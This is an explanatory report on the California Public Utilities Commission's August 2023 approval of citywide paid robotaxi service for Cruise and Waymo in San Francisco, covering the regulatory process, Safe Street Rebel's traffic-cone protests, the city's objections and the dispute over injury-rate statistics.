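# Safe Street Rebel and the August 2023 vote to expand San Francisco's robotaxi service

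## What the commission was asked to decide

On August 10, 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state body that licenses companies to carry passengers, voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge fares for driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, both ran robotaxis, or self-driving taxis. In the weeks before the vote, the activist group Safe Street Rebel stopped the companies' cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, in a campaign timed to the commission's calendar. City agencies fought the same permits through official filings. The cones' effect on the result is hard to judge because the commissioners were voting on a much narrower question than whether San Francisco should have robotaxis.

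### Who decides what

California divides authority over robotaxis between two state agencies and gives its cities very little.

The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where a self-driving car may use public roads. According to the CPUC's *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020), an applicant for a DMV deployment permit must show that it designed its technology to obey the Vehicle Code and local traffic rules. It must also have tested the cars and concluded from its own results that they are safe for public roads. The DMV then approves an operational design domain, meaning the places, hours, speeds and weather in which the company's cars may drive themselves. By the time of the vote, Waymo's and Cruise's domains both covered all of San Francisco around the clock. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's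 *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, Waymo's cars could travel at up to 65 miles per hour, in rain and fog, and into part of San Mateo County. Cruise's were limited to 35 miles per hour and were not authorized to run in extreme weather such as heavy fog, sleet or smoke.

The CPUC regulates robotaxis because they carry passengers. State law puts it in charge of "charter-party carriers", companies that transport people by motor vehicle for compensation, and in 2018 it extended those regulations to self-driving cars. A robotaxi company therefore needs permits from both the DMV and the CPUC. If the DMV suspends its permit, the CPUC permit is automatically suspended too. The CPUC can also modify, suspend or revoke its own permit.

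San Francisco does not issue robotaxi permits. It sought a similar power in 2020, when its two transport agencies, the Municipal Transportation Agency and the County Transportation Authority, joined the Los Angeles Department of Transportation in proposing "sandbox testing". Under that plan, a company could have run a paid service only where the local government had explicitly approved it. The CPUC rejected the proposal. It agreed with the industry that the plan could create a patchwork of conflicting local rules, and objected that it would give cities a "veto power" over any service within their borders.

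The city kept ordinary traffic enforcement, and police could ticket a robotaxi for illegal parking. But California law gave them no way to cite a driverless car for a moving violation, as San Francisco (2023) pointed out in its May 2023 comments on the Cruise application. The city also disputed how far the DMV's approval bound the CPUC. Commission staff took the approved domain as given and declined to shrink it. San Francisco's lawyers read it as an upper limit on commercial service, which would have left the CPUC free to license fewer hours or fewer streets.

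### The rules of 2020

The CPUC's first robotaxi programs, in 2018, were pilots in which companies could not charge for rides. The commission banned fares because it wanted passengers to notice that the service differed from an ordinary taxi and to send back critical comments.

The CPUC lifted the ban on November 19, 2020, in a ruling that became known as the Deployment Decision. It opened two paid programs at once, one for cars with a safety driver (an employee on board who can take over) and one for cars without. By then seven companies held pilot permits and had driven more than 600,000 miles in total, all with a test operator in the car. The CPUC had not yet issued any permits under its driverless pilot, so it wrote the rules for paid driverless service without any record of driverless passenger service in California to draw on.

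To get a driverless deployment permit, a company had to meet the usual conditions for a charter carrier, such as insurance and vehicle inspections, and others that were specific to the technology, including these:

- It had to hold a DMV deployment permit.
- It had to attest that at least one car representative of its fleet had operated on California roads for 30 days after the DMV issued that permit.
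- It had to explain how it would tell passengers that the car had no driver and let them accept or decline the ride.
- It had to submit a passenger safety plan.

The CPUC exercised most of its own judgment in assessing the safety plan. A company had to explain how it would reduce the risks of riding with no driver, respond to hostile people inside or outside the car, help customers find and enter the right vehicle, let them reach staff during the ride, and deal with complaints. These measures also had to work for passengers with disabilities. A company that wanted strangers to share rides also had to say how it would prevent assaults, but neither Cruise nor Waymo proposed shared rides. The requirements concern the people in the car and only indirectly cover others, such as bus riders stuck behind a stalled robotaxi or firefighters trying to get past one.

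The CPUC adopted four broad goals (passenger safety, wider access, better transport for poorer communities, and lower emissions) but declined to "prescribe targets" for any of them, so applicants had no performance test to pass. It chose instead to collect quarterly data and revisit the matter once the industry had matured. San Francisco's agencies had wanted a street-safety goal covering all road users and an expert committee to judge whether each applicant's cars drove more safely than a typical human. The CPUC replied that the DMV was responsible for judging the driving.

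The 2020 rules also set no schedule for growth. A company did not have to start with fifty cars, or at night, or outside downtown, and then earn the right to expand. The CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), which approved Waymo's permit, set no limit on fleet size because the 2020 rules prescribed no particular progression. The two San Francisco agencies had challenged those rules almost immediately, on December 23, 2020, and lost, according to the CPUC's *Order Modifying Certain Holdings of Decision 20-11-046 and Denying Rehearing*.

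### What the vote changed

Cruise was the first company to use the new program. It applied on November 5, 2021, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19137*, and its permit took effect on June 2, 2022, according to the CPUC's *Phase I Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Program Advice Letter Status*. The permit covered paid rides at night in part of the city. In 2023, Cruise was asking to expand its existing permit, while Waymo was asking for its first. The table is based on the CPUC's press release from the day of the vote (CPUC, 2023).

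| Service in San Francisco | Cruise before | Waymo before | Both after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid rides, no safety driver | Limited areas, 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. | Not allowed | Whole city, all hours |
| Free rides, no safety driver | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours | No change |
| Paid rides, safety driver on board | Whole city, all hours | Whole city, all hours | No change |

The vote changed only the first row of the table. If the commissioners had voted no, residents would still have seen empty cars on the street at noon.

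On August 7, three days before the vote, the CPUC held a public meeting on how robotaxis dealt with police and fire crews. Prashanthi Raman, Cruise's vice president of global government affairs, opened by telling the commissioners that they were not voting "to increase or decrease the number of Cruise vehicles on the road", according to the CPUC's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023). The DMV had already given Cruise a permit to run a commercial service at full scale, including deliveries, and the resolution before the CPUC would only let it charge for all of its rides instead of some.

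San Francisco thought this missed the point. In its May comments, the city had warned of a fleet that would start at 100 vehicles and then grow at Cruise's sole discretion. After the vote, in an August 16 motion asking the CPUC to suspend Cruise's new authority, San Francisco (2023) argued that permission to run a commercial service "incentivizes expansion". It cited Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, who had said on a General Motors earnings call on July 25 that the city could absorb several thousand robotaxis at a minimum. Cruise then had 390, and Vogt expected to reach several times that scale within six months.

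Davis Wright Tremaine, which advises companies in the transport industry, was skeptical, writing that the city would have to explain why fares by themselves would expand a service that the companies could already offer free. Companies had given much of that explanation themselves in 2020, when the CPUC was considering fares. Lyft and Zoox argued that fares would help cover operating costs. The San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance opposed fares because they would encourage companies to deploy at scale before anyone understood the effects. Waymo's reaction to the vote also suggests that fares would help the service expand. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the permit "the true beginning of our commercial operations in San Francisco", in a statement carried by Local News Matters' *Advocates, critics divide over safety of robotaxis after regulators OK expansion* (2023), and the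 company had more than 100,000 people on its waiting list.

Raman was right about the permits, but her statement was a poor guide to how many cars San Francisco would see. A company that must give rides away loses money on each one, so it has a reason to keep its fleet small, and the vote removed that reason.

### How an advice letter works

Both companies applied by advice letter, a written application that the CPUC judges against rules it has already adopted. Staff in its Consumer Protection and Enforcement Division check the letter and draft a resolution approving or rejecting it, and the commissioners vote on the draft. For Waymo, staff asked whether the application was complete and whether the passenger safety plan was complete and reasonable. For Cruise, which already had a permit, they asked whether its revised safety plan was complete and reasonable.

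The CPUC changes its rules through a separate process called a rulemaking, and it had one open on robotaxis throughout 2023. On May 25, a commissioner began work in that rulemaking on new data-reporting requirements. The August 7 meeting was formally part of the rulemaking, not either application. Any rules the CPUC adopted this way would also bind companies that already had permits, which made it easier for staff to recommend approving the applications first and tightening the rules afterward.

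Waymo filed a "Tier 3" letter, which only the commissioners can decide. Cruise filed a "Tier 2" letter, which staff can sometimes decide on their own, so its expansion might never have come to a public vote. According to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), which approved Cruise's expansion, staff concluded that the letter raised "policy concerns and substantive issues" better left to the commission. They had reached that conclusion by May 11, when they circulated the draft resolution, eight weeks before Safe Street Rebel announced its July campaign, so the cones cannot have influenced it.

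Outsiders had two formal chances to object in writing. First, any person or group could submit a protest within 20 days after a company filed its letter. Staff extended this period twice, once for the year-end holidays and once because San Francisco's transport agencies asked for more time.

| Step | Waymo (TL-19144) | Cruise (TL-19145) |
|---|---|---|
| Company files advice letter | December 12, 2022 | December 16, 2022 |
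| 20-day protest period ends | January 2, 2023 | January 5, 2023 |
| Deadline after holiday extension | January 10 | January 12 |
| Deadline after the city's request | January 30 | February 1 |
| Staff circulate draft resolution | May 11 | May 11 |
| Written comments close | May 31 | May 31 |
| Commissioners vote | August 10 | August 10 |

Under the CPUC's general order on advice letters, a protest may not reopen a question that the commission has already settled or rest purely on policy objections. Combined with the 2020 decision, these limits ruled out most of what a critic of robotaxis would want to say. The CPUC had already left out of its rules, or expressly refused, requirements that the cars first meet a safety standard, expand in stages or have the city's consent. A permissible protest would have had to identify something like a gap in the paperwork or a weakness in the passenger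 safety plan. San Francisco later challenged the procedure itself in its *Application for Rehearing of Resolution TL-19145*, calling the informal advice letter process "procedurally inadequate" and arguing that the CPUC had failed to build a proper evidentiary record.

The second chance to comment came with the draft resolutions. State law requires at least 30 days of public review before the commissioners can vote, with written comments due in the first 20. Staff sent out notice of both drafts on May 11, and comments closed on May 31.

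City agencies filed the only timely protest against each letter, and they commented again in May. The CPUC did not list Safe Street Rebel among the groups that filed in either round. The period for written comments had ended five weeks before the group announced its campaign on July 5. Members of the public could still speak in person, and twenty did so at the August 7 meeting.

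## The traffic cone protests and the postponed July vote

After written comments closed, Safe Street Rebel urged San Franciscans to speak at the CPUC's July meeting and showed them how to stop robotaxis.

### Who the protesters were

Strong Towns' *Autonomous Taxis Are Causing (Dangerous) Headaches for San Franciscans* describes Safe Street Rebel as a decentralized group that wants "car-free spaces, transit equity, and the end of car dominance". Members wear masks on the street and give interviews anonymously or under pseudonyms. Many of them work in tech, according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site that sent a reporter out with them.

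The group had been protesting against cars in general for about two years before it turned to robotaxis. It first got attention in 2021, when the city wanted to open the Great Highway, a road along the ocean, to cars. In 2022 its members stood in front of vehicles parked in the Valencia Street bike lane, holding signs that read "So sorry, just a minute", like the notes some drivers leave on their windshields. They also made about two dozen signs for bus stops they thought were too hard to find. The Municipal Transportation Agency took down many of these signs.

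The group's most visible complaint was that robotaxis got in the way of buses and emergency vehicles, which the fire department also complained about. One member told Disconnect, a technology blog, that the cars blocked buses "basically every night" when they failed, turned on their hazard lights and sat there until a technician came. The group also expected robotaxis to add to traffic, as it believed Uber and Lyft had done a decade earlier after promising the opposite. It called the cars a "surveillance nightmare" and had some evidence for this, since San Francisco police had asked for footage from self-driving cars at least ten times, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gizmodo's *San Francisco Protesters Are Decorating Self-Driving Cars With Traffic Cones*.

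Safe Street Rebel's broadest objection was that robotaxis drew money and attention away from public transit. The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones* also reports a complaint about pollution from tire wear and battery production, which applies to any electric car.

Better driving would not have satisfied the group. "We believe that all cars are bad, no matter who or what is driving," a member told the news agency AFP (Ramirez and Fonsegrives, *San Francisco's race for robo-taxis cleaves sharp divide over safety*, 2023). Several cyclists who commented under Mission Local's story thought robotaxis were an odd target, because they felt safer around them than around human drivers. That may be a fair point about collisions, but it does not answer the complaint about transit. The group was raising the kind of policy objection that the advice letter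 rules excluded.

### The Week of Cone

A few Safe Street Rebel members got the idea of using traffic cones at Critical Mass, a regular group bike ride through the city, when they saw that someone had disabled a driverless car by putting a cone on it. They had been looking for a way to protest directly against robotaxis, a member told Disconnect, and cones were easy to find and looked striking in pictures.

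On July 5, the group posted "Welcome to Week of Cone" and told followers that the CPUC would vote on July 13 to expand self-driving cars in San Francisco. In an accompanying video, which Taylor quoted in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (2023), the group told viewers to find a cone, make sure the car was empty, and place the cone gently on the hood. The activists also urged residents to take part in the meeting. The member told Disconnect that most people had not known about the vote, and that the group wanted to publicize it along with the cars' problems.

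The group was partly wrong about what the vote would change. The member said it would let the companies carry passengers at all hours "instead of just at night", but both could already offer free rides at all hours.

Nobody outside the companies seems to have known exactly why the cones worked. Mission Local wrote that the cars treated a cone as a sign of an emergency, while Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* attributed the effect to blocked sensors. Waymo told reporters that the activists misunderstood how its cars operate. Neither company answered when NPR asked why a cone could disable a car, according to KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, which carried NPR's report. A disabled car turned on its hazard lights and stayed where it was until someone came to deal with it.

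A Mission Local reporter joined the group on Saturday, July 8, its fourth night out that week. Four people on bicycles, with cones in their front baskets, met at Duboce Park at about 9:30 p.m. They waited along the Wiggle, a flat, zigzagging bike route, and counted about eight self-driving cars in 45 minutes. They stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle of Steiner Street, then another Cruise at Fell and Baker streets at 10:40 p.m., and went home at 11.

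The members mistook a Waymo with dark windows for an empty car and tried to put a cone on it, and the woman inside swore at them. Afterward they agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure that a car had no passengers. Their other rules were to stay away from bus stops, leave cars alone in the middle of an intersection, and never take a cone that was marking a real hazard. The cones they used that night had the name of the utility PG&E on them, and the members said they had "migrated" from another part of the city.

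The group stopped only three cars in one evening and about ten on its busiest night that week, and it sometimes caught the same Cruise car more than once. But one post had about 4.6 million views within days, and some 35 media outlets had asked for interviews, so members took turns giving them. They turned down Fox News twice. One member thought the protest had spread because a car with a cone on its hood was funny even to people who liked robotaxis. By July 10, the original video was no longer on TikTok, though copies were circulating on other platforms. TikTok did not answer Taylor's questions about why the video was gone.

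### Complaints from the companies and the city

Waymo called coning "vandalism" that "encourages unsafe and disrespectful behavior on our roadways", and said it would report interference with its cars to the police. Cruise pointed to its free rides for late-night workers and its meal deliveries for people short of food, and warned that blocking its cars "risks creating traffic congestion for local residents". It also told Taylor that the cones had little impact on its fleet.

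The city's transit agency was fighting the companies' applications, but it wrote on Twitter that it did not support anything likely to leave more "disabled AVs" (autonomous vehicles) around the city. The protesters were in an awkward position because they were causing the same kind of stalls they objected to. Their rules about bus stops and intersections were meant to keep the protest "provocative" instead of disruptive, and probably limited the harm, but two of the three cars they stopped on July 8 were in the middle of a street on a busy bike route.

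It was unclear whether coning was a crime. The San Francisco police had not answered that question when Mission Local published its story, and members admitted that the cones were "more edgy" legally than their earlier protests. A commenter on the story listed Vehicle Code sections against vehicle tampering and malicious mischief, but it is not obvious that a cone resting on a hood amounts to either. In late August, members would still speak to NPR only anonymously because the law was unclear. Mission Local and NPR both watched members stop cars, and neither reported an arrest.

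### How many cars the cones stopped

There is no reliable count of conings. Ramirez and Fonsegrives wrote on July 16 that activists had stopped cars "dozens of times" in the previous week. KPIX's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023), published on July 25, also reported dozens, but over two weeks. Neither report gives a source for its figure. The group had invited the whole city to join in, so it may not have known the total either.

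Cruise's own records give a rough check. At the August 7 meeting, Prashanthi Raman told the commissioners that the company had counted 177 "vehicle retrieval events" between January 1 and July 18, according to the CPUC's transcript. In each, a car got stuck in San Francisco and field staff had to go out to it. Raman gave the causes as percentages, which convert to the approximate numbers below.

| Cause given by Cruise | Share | Approximate events |
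|---|---|---|
| Product issues, such as faulty tablets, windows or doors | 54% | 96 |
| Unwanted public interactions | 22% | 39 |
| Operations: remote staff told the car to stop too soon | 17% | 30 |
| Loss of service from Cruise's internal systems | 7% | 12 |

If Cruise counted coned cars at all, it most likely counted them as unwanted public interactions, which Raman described as "tire slashing, window breaking or interfering with the safe operation of the AV". The last phrase easily covers a cone on the hood, but Raman did not mention cones or say how many events were of each kind. Cruise also did not break the 39 events down by date. Only the last two weeks of the period came after Safe Street Rebel's announcement, so slashed tires and broken windows from January to June could account for nearly all 39. If a passerby took the cone off and the car drove away, Cruise's staff would not have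 had to retrieve the car.

The activists' claims could still be true. If they stopped three dozen cars by July 18 and half belonged to Cruise, those 18 would fit easily within the 39. Several hundred conings of Cruise cars would not, unless most ended without a visit from staff.

Waymo reported 58 unexpected stops, but that count covers only cars serving public riders through June 30. It excludes stops caused by the protesters, who began their campaign in July and looked for empty cars.

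Even if all 39 events in Cruise's data were conings, its cars still got stuck about 138 times for other reasons, more than three times as often. A Safe Street Rebel organizer made a similar argument to NPR: "We don't really need traffic cones to show how vulnerable they are."

### Why the vote moved to August

The CPUC postponed its vote from July 13 to August 10. The member who spoke to Disconnect said that the vote had still been scheduled until the afternoon of Monday, July 10, and Gizmodo reported that the CPUC delayed it on Tuesday. Safe Street Rebel called the delay "a sign that our campaign is working".

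The CPUC told the television station ABC7 that a commissioner had asked for the postponement, but it did not explain why, as Curry reported in *CPUC delays vote on expanding autonomous cars in San Francisco* (2023).

That commissioner was almost certainly Genevieve Shiroma, who was in charge of the CPUC's rulemaking on robotaxis. The CPUC's *Public Agenda 3531* (2023), for the August 10 meeting, lists both resolutions' earlier dates, June 29 and July 13, with "Shiroma" in parentheses after each. The name does not simply identify the commissioner assigned to the item, because an unrelated clean energy financing item that was also assigned to Shiroma and moved from July 13 is marked "Staff" instead.

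The first postponement came before the Week of Cone. The commissioners first planned to vote on June 29, but according to Tech Brew (2023), the CPUC called off that vote a day ahead, citing "further review". In the preceding days, unions representing San Francisco's firefighters, police officers and deputy sheriffs had written to the commission asking it to reject the expansion. CBS News' *Vote postponed on robotaxi expansion amid first responder backlash* reported the delay alongside complaints from emergency crews. Safe Street Rebel announced its campaign a week later. The CPUC's *Public Agenda 3530* (2023), dated July 7, still listed both resolutions for approval on July 13, and already had Shiroma's name beside the June date.

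Reporters and lobbyists offered various explanations for the second delay:

- Pete Bigelow, who covers self-driving cars for *Automotive News*, told ABC7 that he thought Cruise and Waymo had not given the CPUC enough data.
- 48 Hills' *CPUC delays decision on robotaxis in SF; drivers ask for loan repayment* described the reasons as "not clear to anyone", but suggested that Shiroma wanted more time to go through the application and the many letters opposing it.
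- The Bay Area Council, a business group that supported the companies, blamed both delays on concerns raised by San Francisco officials, in Bay Area Council's *Council Pushes for Expansion of Autonomous Vehicles to Realize Safety, Environmental Benefits*.
- Axios wrote that the CPUC had acted "amid the rising pressure", after describing both the officials' complaints and the cones.
- Ramirez and Fonsegrives wrote that the "mounting controversy seems to be having some effect". They had just described the city's objections, including a letter about 92 incidents.

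Bigelow's explanation is the best supported. At a CPUC meeting in June, commissioners had asked both companies for data on "minimal risk conditions", in which a car that cannot continue brings itself to a safe stop. Neither company's representatives could provide it. Waymo's representatives said the company had nothing that matched the proposal and would have to develop it. Shiroma then called the August 7 meeting, where the CPUC asked the companies how often their cars stopped unexpectedly and why. Waymo warned that it had not had enough time to check its answers fully. The commission therefore spent at least part of the extra month getting the kind of data it had lacked in June, which is consistent with Bigelow's explanation but does not prove that Shiroma asked for the delay for that reason.

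Only Safe Street Rebel directly credited its campaign with the delay. Axios and AFP came close, but both were writing about the protests and the official opposition together. The cone protests cannot explain why the vote moved from June 29. They could have influenced the second delay, since millions of people had seen them by then, which may have made it easier for a commissioner who wanted more time to ask for it. But this is a guess, as the same commissioner had already postponed the same two items once, and the emergency services' complaints remained unresolved.

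### From July 13 to August 10

The commissioners met on July 13 without voting on robotaxis. Emily Loper, a vice president of the Bay Area Council, came anyway and urged them to approve both applications without further delay. Opponents postponed a rally they had planned against the expected approval. That day, Cruise ran full-page advertisements in the *New York Times* and several California newspapers, saying "humans are terrible drivers" and citing 42,795 deaths in car crashes the year before.

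Safe Street Rebel kept protesting after its advertised week ended. When KPIX reported on the group on July 25, masked members were still riding out at night to wait for driverless cars along the cars' busiest routes. The group also publicized breakdowns it had not caused. On July 23 it posted that two stalled Cruise cars had trapped drivers by blocking both ends of a street, and by late August it had cataloged hundreds of near misses and blunders by the two companies' cars. A spokesman who called himself John told KPIX that the group wanted regulators to "listen to the people who are actually affected by it", and that the protests would continue until there was more accountability.

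## The city's objections and the commission's written answer

San Francisco's agencies had been asking the CPUC to restrain robotaxis since January 25, 2023, more than five months before the Week of Cone. Unlike Safe Street Rebel, they did not object to the cars as such. In SFMTA's *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Waymo* (2023), filed on May 31, the city wrote that it had not opposed letting Waymo run some commercial service. It objected to the scale of Waymo's request, and to a process that left every later decision about growth to the company. (SFMTA is the city's Municipal Transportation Agency.)

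### What the city asked for

SFMTA, the County Transportation Authority and the Mayor's Office on Disability jointly protested each application. They asked the CPUC to:

- keep the service out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours
- let each fleet grow only in specified steps
- create new measures of whether driverless cars were ready, and publish the results for at least 30 days before approving any new or larger service
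- hold a workshop on data, changes in the industry and access for disabled people.

The limits would come off gradually, as a company filed data showing that its cars were causing fewer problems.

Most of this depended on data the city did not have. The CPUC did not require companies to report unplanned stops, and the companies had claimed confidentiality for the operating data they did submit, so the public saw only redacted versions. SFMTA wanted to know how the technology was affecting the city's streets, "as distinct from how the industry hopes and asserts that it will".

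The city kept its own log, drawn from 911 calls, city employees, news reports and social media. Callers to 911 reported 92 unplanned stops between May 29 and December 31, 2022, most involving Cruise. According to SFMTA's *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Authorization for Cruise* (2023), the city received 101 reports of all kinds about Cruise's driverless cars in the last seven months of 2022 and 154 in the first four months of 2023. Reports about Waymo rose from 5 in January to 30 in April.

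In one of these incidents, on January 13, a Waymo drove into a construction site and stopped just short of an open trench where city employees were working. Ten days later, a Cruise car entered a fire scene, and a firefighter had to bang on its hood and smash its window to make it stop. On March 21, two Cruise cars drove through tape closing off a street, and one got tangled in power lines that a storm had brought down.

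The log could not show whether the cars were driving worse or just driving more, since both companies were expanding. About 80 percent of the incidents involving Cruise happened between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m., but the city admitted this might mean either that the cars had trouble in the dark or only that most of them were out then. The city still thought the timing was a reason to keep them away from rush hour, when a stalled car would hold up far more people.

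In May, the city also argued that the California Environmental Quality Act required an environmental review before any approval. It expected robotaxis to add traffic as Uber and Lyft had, by drawing people away from transit, cycling and walking. City planners had estimated that a charging site for one robotaxi fleet could generate 8.4 to 9.8 million extra vehicle miles. Like Safe Street Rebel, the city complained about air pollution from tire wear, which electric cars also cause.

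### Who else wrote to the CPUC

San Francisco had some allies. The California Transit Association wanted the CPUC to expand the service in stages, citing robotaxis that had blocked buses and light rail. Santa Monica, which commented only on Waymo, wanted a public review after each stage. The city had a direct stake because Waymo was already testing and mapping there, according to Santa Monica Next's *City Offers a Sneak Peek at Its Waymo Strategy with Strong Letter* (2023).

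The Los Angeles Department of Transportation went further than San Francisco. It asked the CPUC to declare that cities had permitting authority over robotaxis, including the power to decide how many could operate and where. It also wanted companies to join a data-sharing system through which a city could send its street rules to the vehicles and check, almost in real time, whether the vehicles were following them. About 500 Los Angeles taxis already used the system.

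The supporters were far more numerous. The table uses the CPUC's figures for Waymo and the CPUC's for Cruise.

| Written submissions | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| On the application: support | 38 | 39 |
| On the application: protest | 1 | 1 |
| On the application: concern | 2 | 2 |
| On the draft resolution: support | 23 | 27 |
| On the draft resolution: conditional support | 1 | 1 |
| On the draft resolution: concern or opposition | 3 | 2 |

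The companies' own comments are among the 23 and the 27. (The CPUC names only 22 supporters of the Waymo draft, so it may have miscounted.)

Many of the letters came from business and technology groups. The California Chamber of Commerce (2022), for example, wrote that Cruise would connect San Francisco businesses with new customers. About eleven of Waymo's 38 letters came from disability groups, including the American Council of the Blind, the United Spinal Association and the Epilepsy Foundation of Northern California. People who cannot drive have an obvious interest in driverless cars. Waymo also had letters from Mothers Against Drunk Driving, senior centers, four state legislators and a toy program run by San Francisco firefighters. Cruise's supporters included neighborhood merchants, an electrical workers' union and a member of the Los Angeles City Council, although that city's transportation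 department was opposed.

These totals are a poor measure of public opinion. The single protest against each company represented three agencies of the city where the cars would run, while anyone with an interest in the outcome could send a letter of support. The CPUC's test for a permit also didn't depend on how many people were in favor. The CPUC did repeat the letters' list of benefits in both resolutions. The letters were as much about policy as the city's objections were, but the rule against pure policy arguments applied only to protests.

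### The August 7 meeting

Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson told the commissioners that firefighters had filed 55 written reports of interference by robotaxis, up from the 18 the city had listed at the end of May. The slide showed only 50 because five more had come in over the weekend. Robotaxis had stopped in front of fire stations, blocked engines on their way to calls, and driven into emergency scenes. Crews had sometimes spent 30 minutes looking after a single car. Nicholson complained that it was not firefighters' job to babysit the vehicles and considered them "still not ready for prime time".

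Cruise's representatives gave a very different account, saying that the company's cars had encountered emergency scenes 168,000 times from January 1 to July 18 and got through 98 to 99 percent of them without help. Cruise had also searched its records of 177 vehicle retrievals for key words suggesting emergency crews, and found two cases. It said the crews had been able to get around the car in both.

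Emergency workers were directing traffic at four of Waymo's 58 unexpected stops, around fallen trees at two and for other reasons at the other two.

Commissioner Darcie Houck asked the companies to reconcile their handful of incidents with the fire department's much longer list. Prashanthi Raman of Cruise replied that there was no agreed definition of an unexpected stop, so the company had come up with its own, and had not had time to check all the data by hand. The CPUC's transcript and the city's filings show how little the counts have in common:

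| Count | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Fire department: 55 | Interference by either company's cars that firefighters wrote up |
| Cruise: 168,000 | Every encounter with an emergency scene, troublesome or not |
| Cruise: 177, of which 2 involved emergency crews | Stuck cars that field staff had to go out to |
| Waymo: 58, of which 4 had emergency workers present | Stuck cars that staff or emergency workers had to retrieve, during public passenger service only |
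| City: almost 600 | Stops, erratic driving and illegal moves that the public or city workers reported |

If a Cruise car stopped in front of a fire engine and a remote employee took two minutes to find it a way out, the fire department would count the encounter as interference, while Cruise would count it as resolved without a retrieval. By Cruise's own figures, remote staff had to help at roughly 1,700 to 3,400 emergency scenes, and their help was not enough on 17 occasions. Any of these encounters could have delayed a crew without becoming one of the two retrievals.

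Julia Friedlander, speaking for the city, confirmed that the problem had occurred in practice. City officials and the companies had recently reviewed a few of the worst incidents, and none counted as a retrieval or a minimal risk condition. The companies' answer about stuck cars therefore did not address the fire department's main complaint, which was about cars getting in the way.

The 168,000 figure is also hard to interpret. It works out to one emergency scene every 12 or 13 miles, whereas Waymo reported meeting an active emergency vehicle about once every 100 miles. Waymo's figure includes driving in other cities, but a gap that large suggests Cruise was counting much more loosely. A looser definition adds many easy encounters, which raises the success rate.

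The city's figures included only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and the city thought it was missing most of them. SFMTA later cited "almost 600 unique incidents" from these reports when it asked for a rehearing. Publicity could have made people more likely to report incidents, and some of the growth in the fire department's count may have come from firefighters learning to write them up. Friedlander said that the worst month in the wider log was June, before the Week of Cone began, so the cone protests do not explain the trend there.

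Neither the companies nor the officials mentioned coning or Safe Street Rebel during the panel on emergency crews. They came closest when Raman referred to "unwanted public interactions" and Waymo's David Margines mentioned pedestrians whose actions stopped a car from continuing. The transcript's index lists the twenty members of the public who spoke afterward by a single name each, with no affiliation, so it is unclear from the index whether any belonged to the group. Neither resolution mentions the cone protests.

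Chief Nicholson also warned that if the CPUC gave the companies full authorization, they would have no reason to work with the fire department. Friedlander had just thanked the commissioners for their attention, which had led to "very, very positive meetings" with the companies in recent weeks. The city was finally getting cooperation while the permits were pending, so it had a practical reason to want them to stay pending.

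### The dispute over injury rates

The draft resolutions described both companies' safety records as good. San Francisco objected that the CPUC had never explained how it would tell a good record from a bad one, and tried to calculate the injury rates itself.

For June through November 2022, the city found two Waymo collisions with injuries in 1,922,825 miles. That is 104 per 100 million miles, or about 105 using the CPUC's rounded figure of 1.9 million miles. The national average for 2021 was 80 injuries per 100 million miles, so the city concluded that Waymo's rate was 1.3 times as high.

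Two collisions are too few to support that conclusion. If injury collisions happen at random at a steady underlying rate, a count of two is compatible with a wide range of rates. The results below use the standard calculation, an exact 95 percent Poisson interval. The city did not include a range for either company.

| June to November 2022 | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | 1,922,825 | 789,976 |
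| Collisions with injuries | 2 | 4 |
| Rate per 100 million miles | 104 | 506 |
| 95 percent range | 13 to 376 | 138 to 1,296 |

Waymo could have been anywhere from six times safer than the national average to almost five times more dangerous, so the CPUC was right to complain of an "unacceptably high degree of statistical error and uncertainty." It used the same words about Cruise, but they are less convincing there because Cruise's range lies entirely above 80, and bad luck alone is unlikely to explain its rate.

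The comparison had other problems. The city compared robotaxi collisions with injuries nationally, which made the robotaxis look better because one collision can injure several people. It may also have counted some robotaxi miles twice, which would have had the same effect. But comparing cars in a dense city with a national average that includes freeways and country roads made the robotaxis look worse. The CPUC objected that the city had not adjusted for the type of road or its surroundings. A fair benchmark would probably have been higher than 80, but neither side offered one.

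The CPUC's remaining objection was about fault. According to Waymo, in one of its two collisions a driver swerved around a merging Waymo without touching it and later claimed to have been hurt in contact with a pickup truck. In the other, a car rear-ended a Waymo waiting at a red arrow, and Waymo's test driver reported back pain. In three of the four Cruise collisions, the Cruise car was also hit from behind, and in one of those the safety driver had already taken control. Excluding that last collision lowers Cruise's rate to 380, with a range from 78 to 1,110, which just reaches the national average.

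The city had anticipated this argument, pointing out that the companies write these crash reports and tend to blame the other driver. Federal safety regulators had also noted that many drivers who rear-ended self-driving vehicles seemed to be reacting to a sudden, unnecessary stop. If so, being hit from behind does not clear the robotaxi of fault. The CPUC acknowledged that the reports did not establish fault, which weakens its case as much as the city's.

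A safety driver was present in both Waymo collisions and three of the four Cruise ones. The CPUC was therefore correct that Waymo's driverless cars had not been in a collision with injuries, but the city's figures provide little evidence for or against driverless service.

The CPUC applied a looser standard to its own conclusion. It was "encouraged" that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its paid permit, none with injuries. But Cruise had driven just 87,283 miles under that permit, according to SFMTA. That is a collision about every 17,500 miles, a rate at which the average American driver would have almost one a year. It is also too few miles to show that Cruise was safe, if 790,000 were too few to show that it was dangerous. Cruise told the August 7 meeting that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, but the CPUC did not rely on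 that figure in its resolution.

### How the CPUC answered

CPUC staff began their reply by finding that the city's filings did not qualify as protests, because the city was trying to reopen the 2020 rules and relying on policy objections. Staff treated the filings as ordinary responses and discussed them anyway.

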